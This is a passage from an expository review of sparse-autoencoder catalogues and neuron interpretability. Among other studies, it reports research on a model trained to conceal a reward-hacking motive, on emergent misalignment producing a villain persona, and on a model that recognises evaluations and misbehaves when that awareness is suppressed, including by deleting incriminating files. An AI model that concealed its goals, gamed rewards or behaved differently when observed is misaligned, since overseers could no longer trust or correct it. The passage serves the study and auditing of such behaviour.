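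Both studies used SAEs with 16,384 latents and the lowest L0 setting. These SAEs are narrower and sparser than the ones *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends, so any weak results might not apply to the recommended ones. The audit of labels varied both width and L0, however, and its main pattern held.

Some studies use the catalogues to investigate or control models. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses latents to steer models from several families, including Gemma 3, towards step-by-step reasoning. A prompt can also ask for such reasoning, so the latents are mainly interesting as evidence of how the models start to reason. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) uses public transcoders for the Qwen 3 models, each with 163,840 latents, to study planning in models of different sizes. It concludes that planning emerges as models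 grow, which is a finding about the models rather than the dictionaries.

There seems to be no public count of how many people use the catalogues or how many studies they have led to. Google DeepMind's paper on Gemma Scope 2 mentions a surge of research with SAEs but gives no figure. Google DeepMind's landing page for the suite on Hugging Face, which hosts the files, does not track downloads, and the files are in other repositories. Nobody can say what share of catalogue searches succeed without a count of attempts, and unsuccessful searches are less likely to appear in papers.

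| Study | Main finding | Catalogue | Comparison with simpler methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrando and colleagues | Latents for known and unknown names affect whether a model declines to answer | Gemma Scope and Llama Scope | Main experiments use random latents and directions, with no linear probe or difference of averages |
| Cywiński and colleagues, May 2025 | With five guesses per attempt, latents reveal 55 per cent of secret words | Gemma Scope | Logit lens finds 75 per cent, and another model guessing from hints finds 95 |
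| Cywiński and colleagues, October 2025 | Latents help an auditor guess three kinds of secret | Gemma Scope and Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B | Starting the model's reply works better |
| Marks and colleagues | Switching off 55 latents almost removes a gender cue | Their own SAEs for Pythia-70M | Better than neurons and a concept-based classifier, but deleting gendered words also works well |
| Chopra | Fine-tuning changes latents much more than raw activations | Gemma Scope 2 | Principal components find the directions, and latents only name them |

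## What AI companies have discovered with private dictionaries

The most cited safety findings from sparse autoencoders come from dictionaries that outsiders cannot run. Anthropic and OpenAI trained these dictionaries on their own models, whose weights are private, and at most let the public view pages for individual latents. The companies also had their models' training data and training checkpoints, which users of Gemma Scope do not have. They were therefore better placed to make discoveries than users of public dictionaries, but their results are much harder for outsiders to check.

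### Two dictionaries from 2024

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, May 2024) describes three SAEs that Anthropic trained on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a model then in public use. The largest had 34 million latents, but 65 per cent were inactive, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left about 12 million. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2024) describes OpenAI's dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. OpenAI had changed the training procedure to prevent inactive latents, and only 7 per cent were inactive by the same test. That left about 15 million, more than in Anthropic's largest dictionary, which was about twice the size.

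Gao and colleagues also replaced GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of its computing power would, so the dictionary left out a good deal that GPT-4 uses. Gao and colleagues preferred this comparison to a common measure by which the reconstructions preserved 98.2 per cent of the model's performance. The common measure's baseline is a model with the whole activation set to zero, which performs so badly that even a poor reconstruction scores well. OpenAI released its SAEs for the much older GPT-2 small, but for GPT-4 it released only a website for viewing the latents.

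Anthropic's dictionaries had latents for security holes in code, sycophantic praise, gender bias in professions, manipulation, and AIs that hide their strength until they can seize power. A latent for backdoors in software also fired on pictures of hidden cameras, although the SAE was trained only on text. The latents affected what the model wrote. When the researchers held the sycophantic-praise latent at five times its highest observed strength, Claude lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". When they did the same with the unsafe-code latent, Claude wrote a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security flaw.

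These latents were unsurprising. The researchers could not read millions of entries, so they mostly wrote prompts about a topic and checked which latents fired, often using contrasting prompts to exclude latents for punctuation and other details. Templeton and colleagues warned readers not to infer much from the results, because models were already known to be able to behave in these ways without safety training, and a model may represent lying without lying itself. They wrote that many latents seemed plausibly useful for safety, but that their work had not shown any to be so.

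Anthropic's researchers also found that the strongest latents are not always the ones that matter most to a model's answer, which is a problem for anyone who audits a model by reading them. In one example, Claude correctly named Sacramento as the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The five latents that mattered most to this answer included one for California and one for the Los Angeles Lakers, but these ranked only 97th and 70th by strength. Estimating each latent's effect on the answer identified the important latents much better than ranking by strength, though the researchers acknowledge that they picked a favourable example.

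### A planted motive

Anthropic gave SAEs a more demanding test in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). One group of researchers trained a model to have a secret motive, and four other teams tried to find it. The motive concerned reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training and are meant to match human judgments. The first group made up 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that described them. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws.

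The model also exploited the other five. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except the model's belief that reward models rate them highly, so it had evidently learned to do whatever it thought would score well. At first it readily admitted this, so the researchers also trained it to conceal the motive.

The three teams with access to the training data found the motive, and the fourth team, which had no access, did not. The successful teams found the few documents that described the flaws, and could then read the full list or ask the model for it. They didn't always need an SAE to make progress. For example, when auditors began the model's answer with a fake private note about what it should remember not to mention, the model sometimes revealed that it was avoiding reward models.

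The fastest team used an SAE, and one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The team gave the model a sentence saying that the assistant was an AI with potentially concerning behaviours, then read through the active latents until they found one whose example texts discussed flaws in reward models. Anthropic found the same kind of documents equally well without the model's activations, by using the same sentence as a query in an ordinary semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning.

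The SAE did better when the auditor started from odd behaviour, such as the model putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Searching the training data for that recipe only turns up more recipes, but some of the latents active while the model wrote it were for flaws in reward models. Switching these latents on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. This is the audit's best evidence that an SAE can contribute something that searching the data does not.

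But the SAE's training data seem to have been crucial. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier Anthropic experiments in which AI agents audited the same kind of model. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model's own data, but failed with one whose training data lacked the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have worked partly as an index to those documents. In a real audit, nobody would know which texts to include, and there may be no small set of documents that explains what is wrong.

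### A villain in GPT-4o

OpenAI used a dictionary to explain behaviour that researchers had observed but did not understand. A model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad answers can start behaving badly in general, which is called emergent misalignment. Other researchers had discovered it by training GPT-4o to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, for example, GPT-4o told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank.

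The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations for part of its original training text. They gave 44 test prompts to the model before and after the fine-tuning that made it misaligned, and measured how much each latent's average strength changed. They averaged these changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 latents that increased most.

Next they steered the original model with each of the 1,000 latents, took the 40 that caused the most misalignment, and adjusted the steering strength for each so that no more than a tenth of the answers became incoherent. This left ten latents. The most powerful, which they call the "toxic persona" latent, fired most strongly on quotations from morally dubious characters and, in chat data, on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character. Adding its direction made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain, and subtracting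 it made the misaligned models behave better. Six of the other nine latents were related to sarcasm, such as satirical bad advice and scathing reviews.

Wang and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o had learned many characters from its original training text, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on wrong advice strengthens a character who would give such advice, which also brings out that character's other habits. This explains how training on wrong car advice can lead the model to suggest robbing a bank, and it is more specific than saying the model has become worse.

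The same latent could give early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed wrong answers into correct ones, misalignment appeared in their tests once 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The latent became noticeably more active at only 5 per cent, when the models still scored zero for misalignment. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which also scored zero on the main test.

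The persona finding comes closer to what supporters of tabulation hope for than any result from a public catalogue. The ranking surfaced the villain and sarcasm latents without the researchers searching for them, and steering confirmed that these latents mattered. The researchers also say that SAEs gave them an answer faster than simpler methods of finding directions.

Still, researchers might have guessed at the same explanation without a dictionary, by reading what the models wrote. When they used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers, some of the misaligned versions wrote that they were adopting a "bad boy" persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work from about the same time in which other researchers found that separately trained misaligned models converged on nearly the same direction.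 This makes it less likely that the latent was an accident of one SAE, but it also suggests that researchers could have found the direction without a table of 2.1 million entries.

Wang and colleagues point out that the audit was also easy. They already knew about the bad behaviour and had prompts that produced it, and the fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the change they were looking for was likely to stand out. When they ranked the latents using only the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100. But they needed to know the bad behaviour to find out which of those 100 mattered.

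### Tests that the model recognises

Anthropic has also used SAEs to check models before releasing them, and it reports the results in system cards, the documents that describe how a company tested a new model. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes what Anthropic believes was the first audit of a leading model's internals before release. The model behaved much better than its predecessors in safety tests, but it often said it was being tested, so the researchers wanted to know how it would behave if it thought the tests were real situations.

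The researchers trained an SAE on a version of the model saved partway through its later training, then looked for latents that had become more active between an early version and the final one. On prompts designed to tempt the model into misbehaving, the latents whose activity increased most included ones for fake or suspicious content, fiction, machine-generated text, and AI safety discussions. The top-ten lists also contained latents for word fragments and for colons in data files. People had replaced the automatic labels of all four latents the researchers chose to study, so the discovery depended on someone inspecting the entries closely.

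The researchers then suppressed these four latents, six others related to fiction or simulation, and four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts. One pair was "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". On 100 tempting prompts, the unaltered model mentioned being tested more than 80 per cent of the time and never misbehaved. Suppressing any of the 14 directions made it mention tests less often. Suppressing some of them also made it misbehave, up to 8 or 9 per cent of the time, but for most directions the rate was either zero or between 1 and 5 per cent.

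As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random latents with equal force. This reduced talk of tests less than the original intervention did and caused no misbehaviour, so the strength of the suppression alone does not explain the original result. The effect of the original intervention varied widely between tests. Misbehaviour rose from zero to a few per cent in a test about sabotaging research, but stayed at zero in one about financial crime.

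Even with its awareness of being tested suppressed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved no more than Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved on about 11 per cent of the tempting prompts. Anthropic concludes that this awareness explains only part of the improvement over older models. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception in Apollo's own tests were partly due to the same awareness.

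Another possible explanation for the result is that the alteration simply made the model think less carefully. In one case, the altered model deleted incriminating files without any of the reasoning that usually precedes such an act. The researchers also used the four latents to predict which answers from an unaltered earlier version of the model would be bad, and the predictions were only slightly better than chance. The latents probably play some part in the model's ordinary behaviour, but they explain little of the variation between its answers.

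SAEs were useful here mainly for drawing attention to the change during training. A pair of prompts worked at least as well for suppressing the awareness, as Google DeepMind's team later stressed, and Anthropic's researchers used prompt pairs again in their audit of Claude Opus 4.6. They also found no deception latents among those that had changed most in Sonnet 4.5, which is reassuring only if the dictionary has good latents for deception. A missing latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept, since even Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet lacked latents for many London boroughs.

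Anthropic has since used SAEs for routine monitoring. *Section 4b*, a page of outside notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a program that regularly sampled transcripts from the model's training. It flagged transcripts in which latents for deception, cheating or distress were unusually active, then grouped them and filtered out the harmless ones. *White-Box Interpretability*, another page of the same notes, lists some of the latents in that model's dictionary, including "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Monitoring is a practical use of a table of latents, and SAEs suit it because they take little compute to run on many tokens.

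### Descriptions without a dictionary

In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that does away with the table. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a pair of models, both copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the error

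$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert_2^2$$

where AR is the second model. An SAE has the same aim of accurate reconstruction, but it must describe every activation with latents from a fixed list. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can use any words it likes, so it needs no separate labels and has no catalogue to publish.

This loss does not require the description to make sense to people, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin by training both models on summaries of texts written by Claude. Some early runs without this step produced garbled text, even while the reconstructions improved. The finished NLAs reproduce 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

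The researchers tested NLAs by having an AI agent audit the model with the planted motive. They trained the NLA and a new SAE on general text, without the invented documents. When the agent had the NLA but no access to the model's training data, it found the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without the NLA, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with other interpretability tools. The SAE did not reliably help in any version of the test. It had a latent for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that reward models have flaws, which the agent needed to find.

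The SAE did worse than the NLA in this comparison, which is the clearest between the two methods so far. But an agent with the NLA still failed at least 85 per cent of the time. The NLA also had an advantage, because its two halves were copies of the audited model and had inherited what the model had learned from the invented documents. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models. Agents that could search only the model's original training text, which contained the documents, often found them almost immediately, and the NLA did not help them.

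NLAs have also helped researchers trace a fault that nobody had planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker, well before it wrote any Russian. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and then found such examples. The Qwen Team had corrected a similar fault by suppressing a latent for Chinese, but that did not reveal its cause.

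In other tests, the descriptions suggested that Claude suspected it was being tested more often than it said so. The NLA showed signs of this suspicion in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, where Claude never mentioned it, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations. Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed as expected. The readings rose when the researchers steered the model towards thinking it was in a test, and tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

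However, an NLA's descriptions can include made-up details. One description of Claude planning a rhyme about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the text. False claims about the model's reasoning are harder to catch than false claims about the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise trusting general themes more than details and checking important findings by other means.

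One of those other means is an SAE. In one audit, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculator rigged to return 492 when the right answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, and the NLA's output suggested it had worked out the answer beforehand. Tracing the effects of individual latents supported this by showing that latents for numbers ending in 91 were active before the model used the calculator. Latents come from simple operations on the activation, so an SAE is much less able than a language model to produce a plausible but unfounded explanation.

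SAEs also remain useful because NLAs take a lot of compute. An NLA generates hundreds of tokens about every activation, which makes it impractical to use on a whole long transcript, let alone to monitor a model throughout its training. A company could use SAE latents to flag suspicious passages and an NLA to describe the activations in them.

### What carries over to public catalogues

Outsiders cannot retrain Anthropic's or OpenAI's dictionaries with another random seed, or run a linear probe on the same activations to see whether it would have done as well. They also do not know how many searches found nothing, since companies choose which results to publish. Anthropic's report that its SAE failed in the 2026 audit is more convincing because the company chose to publish it despite having invested heavily in SAEs.

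Researchers have also reproduced the persona finding on open models, so it no longer rests on a private dictionary. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, compared latents in four such models before and after bad fine-tuning. Like OpenAI, they found that latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and deception became more active, while those for safety and the assistant's identity became less active. Steering with a single latent made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of cases, and could return misaligned models almost to normal. They also traced the latents to web documents about villains and domination, which supports OpenAI's view that the characters come from ordinary training text.

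Villains and sarcasm are common in ordinary text, so an SAE trained on such text can learn latents for them. The same is true of "smile", one of the secret words that Cywiński and colleagues recovered with Gemma Scope. The planted motive, by contrast, involves a made-up theory about reward models that appears in hardly any text, and the SAE trained on general data had no latent for it. If rarity explains this, public catalogues should help when fine-tuning strengthens a familiar concept, and do badly when a model has learned something new or rare. Training the SAE further on the model's own data might add the missing latents, but an outside auditor often has no access to that data.

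Anthropic has released NLAs for several open models, along with the code to train more. The main part of the training for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 graphics processors. Gemma Scope 2, a public catalogue, also covers that model, so researchers outside the company could plant a motive in it and compare an NLA with the catalogue, using both a common concept and a rare one.

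## Whether general regularities have come out of the tables

The unknown-name latent in Gemma 2 and the villain latent in GPT-4o are individual findings. Supporters of tabulation also hope for rules that cover many entries and carry over to models nobody has catalogued yet. Researchers have found regular patterns in the dictionaries, and a few can be written as formulas, but some of these patterns describe sparse autoencoders better than language models.

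### How a dictionary grows

Gao and colleagues, who built OpenAI's dictionary for GPT-4, trained SAEs of many sizes and fitted one formula to their reconstruction errors:

$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_n \ln n + \gamma \ln k \ln n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

Here n is the SAE's width, k is the number of latents that fire on each token, and the Greek letters are fitted constants. With k fixed, the first term is a power law in the width. If the exponent were −0.15, each doubling of the width would multiply that term by $2^{-0.15}$, or about 0.90. The second term doesn't contain n, so some error remains however wide the SAE gets.

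The formula predicts how well a bigger SAE will do before anyone trains it, and Anthropic used similar curves to plan its own dictionaries. The general shape was unsurprising, because researchers had known since 2020 that the error of language models falls as a power of their size. The formula describes the SAE's error, so one cannot work out from its six constants which concepts GPT-4 uses or how it combines them.

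Anthropic checked which familiar things, such as chemical elements, cities and animals, had their own latent in its three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet. A dictionary had about an even chance of including a concept whose frequency in the training data was roughly one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, with 12 million live latents, that is about one token in 12 million. By this rule, a dictionary would need around a billion live latents to have an even chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

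Nobody knew that number beforehand, and the rule's predictions could turn out wrong. The rule also fits the failure of Anthropic's SAE to represent the planted theory about reward models, which ordinary text hardly ever mentions. But it is a rule about what an SAE can detect, like a rule for how faint a star a telescope can pick up.

### Parallelograms, lobes and circles

Other researchers have looked for patterns in how the latents' directions are arranged. Neighbouring directions often have related subjects. For example, according to a reader's summary in the LessWrong post *i am the golden gate bridge*, the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet lies close to others about San Francisco and California.

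In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) studied the Gemma Scope latents at three scales. At the smallest, they looked for parallelograms, in which the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen". Their first search of the latents found mostly noise. When they examined the model's own activations for pairs of words, they found that irrelevant properties such as word length distorted the parallelograms, and that removing the directions representing those properties made the parallelograms much clearer. This confirmed a pattern already found in 2013 in word embeddings, the older lists of numbers that represent single words.

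At the middle scale, latents that fire in the same passages also tend to point in similar directions. Those for code and mathematics form a separate region, which Li and colleagues compare to a lobe of the brain. A latent's direction therefore gives some information about which other latents will fire near it, which is useful for organising a catalogue. A pattern like this is unsurprising, though, in a model that treats code differently from prose.

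The least expected result is that, at large scale, the cloud of latents is much wider along some axes than others, whereas a cloud of random directions would spread about equally along all of them. The variance falls roughly as a power law from the widest axis to the narrowest, most steeply in the middle layers. Li and colleagues suggest that these layers compress information into fewer dimensions, but the slope has not led to a prediction about what a model will do.

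Clustering produced a better candidate for a law. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped latents with similar directions, rebuilt the activations using one group at a time, and looked at the resulting shapes. In GPT-2, the days of the week formed a circle when rebuilt from one group, and the months formed a circle when rebuilt from another.

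A circle is a convenient way to store days. Number them from Monday = 0 and put day n at

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi n}{7}\right)$$

On a circle of the seven days, moving forward four days is a turn of four sevenths, which takes Saturday to Wednesday with no special rule for the end of the week. Engels and colleagues tested whether larger models use such circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they replaced only the circular part of an activation with the one for another day, and the answer shifted accordingly.

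Here a table led to a structure that no single entry showed, and an experiment on the model confirmed that the structure mattered. Earlier work had found circles in tiny networks trained to do clock arithmetic, but nobody had shown that models trained on ordinary text use them too. The pattern has also held beyond the original cases. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that several models represent whole numbers on a helix, which combines circles with a straight line.

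The circles are also evidence against the catalogues' assumption that every feature is one direction. They are weaker evidence against the more general idea that activations are sums of parts, because a point on a circle is still a sum of two directions in varying amounts. Many of the same tools therefore work once researchers treat the two directions as a unit, though a catalogue that gives each direction its own page doesn't group them this way.

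### Curves cut into pieces

A quantity such as position in a line of text has many more values than the seven days of the week. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters it has written since the last line break as a position along a curve. Several latents divide the curve, each firing on its own range of counts. In 2026, Goodfire's researchers also studied curved structures that an SAE divides among many latents.

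The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE would do this. Suppose the model represents some quantity as a point on a circle of radius 1. Four latents pointing right, left, up and down can rebuild any point exactly, but usually need two active at once, for a penalty of 2λ. Alternatively, m latents can be spread evenly around the circle so that one is enough. The worst squared error is then

$$\sin^2\!\left(\frac{180^\circ}{m}\right)$$

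which is 0.146 for eight latents and 0.038 for sixteen. With λ = 0.1, sixteen latents cost at most 0.138 per token, against 0.2 for the exact solution. The SAE therefore learns sixteen entries for a single quantity, and a reader of the catalogue sees sixteen concepts.

Each doubling of m cuts the error about fourfold, so a wider SAE can always reduce its error by dividing the curve more finely. In *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Scaling in the Presence of Feature Manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) worked out how this could affect the scaling laws. (A manifold is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.) In the bad case, extra latents mostly divide up a few common curves, and rarer features get none. The error still falls smoothly, so an SAE can follow a scaling law even when widening it reveals almost no new features.

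Catalogue users can check this work's prediction that some families of latents with similar labels lie in order along a curve. The work also gives a reason why wider dictionaries disagree with narrower ones. Both points concern how SAEs distort what they describe, but the curves belong to the model, and researchers found some of them by noticing latents that each captured a piece.

### The same entries in other models

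If two models learn the same features, a catalogue of one model's features also partly describes the other model. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do learn the same features in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*. They ran the same text through pairs of models, matched latents that fired on the same tokens, and compared how the matched latents were arranged in each model. The arrangements were much more similar than when latents were paired at random, especially in the middle layers.

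This is compatible with the finding that two SAEs trained on the same activations can share fewer than half their latents, because the two results use different measures. A comparison of overall arrangements can give a high score even when many individual latents have no close match in the other SAE. That should happen if the SAEs cover much the same regions but divide them differently.

Some of the agreement must also come from the text, since Heap and colleagues found latents with good labels even in networks with random weights. A match is therefore more impressive when it concerns what the model does. The best example is the persona finding. Latents for sarcasm and villainy became more active in GPT-4o after fine-tuning on bad data, and the same happened, as predicted, in four open models that the original researchers had not catalogued.

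### An older table

The largest early table of a language model was a table of neurons, the units that SAEs were supposed to replace. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each label by having GPT-4 predict the neuron's firing from the label alone. Only 1.7 per cent of the neurons scored above 0.7, the point at which a label accounts for about half the variation in firing.

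Many people took the low figure as a reason to give up on neurons. Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, withdrew that reading on 15 October 2026. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates from a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

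A pole is one side of a neuron. In many recent models, a neuron computes a gate and a second value from the activation x and multiplies them:

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x)$$

The function SiLU is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The neuron then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream. Here g, u and w are fixed lists of weights. Because $u \cdot x$ can have either sign, the neuron can add w on some tokens and subtract it on others, and Cammarata counts adding and subtracting as separate jobs. If a neuron's two poles were independent, a rate of 90 per cent clean poles would mean that both were clean in about 81 per cent of neurons.

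### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

Cammarata's main claim is that a neuron responds to things that look unrelated because of "recursive generalization" rather than superposition. In this account, the neuron grows offshoots during training, much as a branch grows smaller branches.

One neuron first detected the letters "iy". It then grew to detect "diy", which contains them, and later "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Each addition is closely related to the one before it, but someone who looked only at the finished neuron would find a string of letters and an English phrase with no obvious connection.

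If superposition is the explanation, the concepts that share a neuron should be largely accidental, and most mixtures should still look arbitrary after close study. If recursive generalization is the explanation, a researcher with checkpoints from training should be able to trace how a neuron went from one meaning to the next. Larger models should also have narrower neurons, because they have room to separate, say, many kinds of car that a small model handles with one neuron. Cammarata reports this trend in versions of InceptionV1, an early image model, that differed in size by a factor of 300. Changes to the architecture also had a large effect. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were readable, but nearly all of them were after later design improvements, with the same model size and data.

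Cammarata also reinterprets the best-known mixed neuron, which fires on the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. He had seen its images hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common, and saw a V shape. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, the neuron also fires on pool tables but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

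People who look for hidden unity in a list can find a link that isn't there. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an essay in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, imagines a neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, and suggests the link could be that Italy makes all of them. The example is meant to support Cammarata's case, but it also shows how easily a clever reader can connect the items in a list. A unifying description is useful if it predicts cases that nobody used to write it. The pool table and the snail are the first such cases, but more are needed.

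HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes a 30 October revision of Cammarata's essay, which clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share a V shape. A table could therefore accurately list the neuron under either "V shapes" or "cats and cars", but only "V shapes" would have counted as one meaning.

### Why 2 per cent and 90 per cent are compatible

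Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, points out that the readability figures of 1.7 and 90 per cent are not directly comparable, partly because they come from different models. The closest to a fair comparison is Hindustan Times' report that Cammarata finds one main meaning in about 70 per cent of 500 randomly chosen neurons from GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 study. A sample of that size is accurate to within about 4 percentage points, so chance cannot account for the gap.

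Much of the difference between the 2023 and 2026 results comes from the standard used to judge a neuron. In 2023, a neuron with one clear meaning would fail if GPT-4 labelled it poorly or predicted its firing badly. In 2026, a neuron passed if whoever examined it judged that it had one main function. Cammarata says the share that passes depends on how weak an activation is included and on what counts as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also fires weakly for other voyages and steam engines. He does not think the exact share is important.

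Cammarata also credits better tools, though he admits his own are imperfect. One of them used only the words before a token as context, so it did not show that some of the Titanic neuron's apparently unrelated firings occur because "boat" comes next.

Goodfire published the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), on 10 November. In it, AI agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and wrote descriptions of them. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. The agents could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which is hard to do with a wrong description.

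Random text is an easy comparison, though. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage in a thousand and the judge is wrong 5 per cent of the time in both directions. In a thousand passages, the judge would wrongly flag about 50 and correctly flag about one. The simulation test is harder. Tigges and colleagues switched a neuron off, which damages the model's predictions, then put back the firing strengths that a model had predicted from the description. For strong firings, this undid 73 per cent of the damage that the method could in principle undo.

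They concentrate on strong activations because those account for most of the neurons' effect on the model's loss. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations raised the loss by 2.9 per cent. Tigges and colleagues call this effect modest, but it may be larger than it sounds. If loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, as early scaling studies found, a model trained with a little over half the compute would have the same 2.9 per cent increase. This is still a better result than that of GPT-4's dictionary, whose reconstructions raised the loss to that of a model trained with only a tenth of the compute, though the two experiments differ in too many ways for a close comparison.

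Most neurons in the study had either a single "mode" (a group of firings with the same role in the network) or one mode that mattered far more than the others. One neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, so the companion paper's claim is weaker than the one in the essay's title.

### Counting what a neuron adds

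Shone and Dunlap, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reached a similar conclusion with a third standard in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (23 November 2026). They looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on a question about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions have little in common, but the neuron pushes the model towards "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the Gospel of John. Its automatic label, written from the texts that activate it, doesn't mention John.

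Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron could still add unrelated concepts at different times. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, they found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds up, a neuron table needs no separate translation for each layer, and researchers could apply the rule to neurons nobody has examined. They also report that a model usually recalls a fact through many neurons, each of which represents something related to it.

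| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | GPT-2 XL neurons whose label predicted their firing with a score above 0.7 | 1.7 per cent |
| Hindustan Times, on Cammarata's sample | GPT-2 XL neurons with one main meaning | about 70 per cent of 500 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B neuron poles with one main job | about 90 per cent |
| Tigges and colleagues | Accuracy in telling passages where a neuron fires from random text | 95 per cent |
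| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases in which a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once | about 1 per cent or fewer |

Some evidence points the other way. *DUNE* (2026), which proposes a way to split neurons into more specific subunits, describes three neurons in the 270-million-parameter Gemma 3 model. One responds to web styling and conversational prose, another to chemistry, biology and software, and the third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The third has the highest label score, 0.93, so a high score does not guarantee that a neuron has a single meaning. Three neurons chosen as illustrations do not show how common such mixtures are. A small model should also have broad neurons on Cammarata's account, although it is hard to see what short route would connect mathematical notation to everyday prose.

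### The dispute

Some people at OpenAI treated the essay as a historic event, but many interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought Cammarata's definition of a neuron with one meaning was too loose, and several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him.

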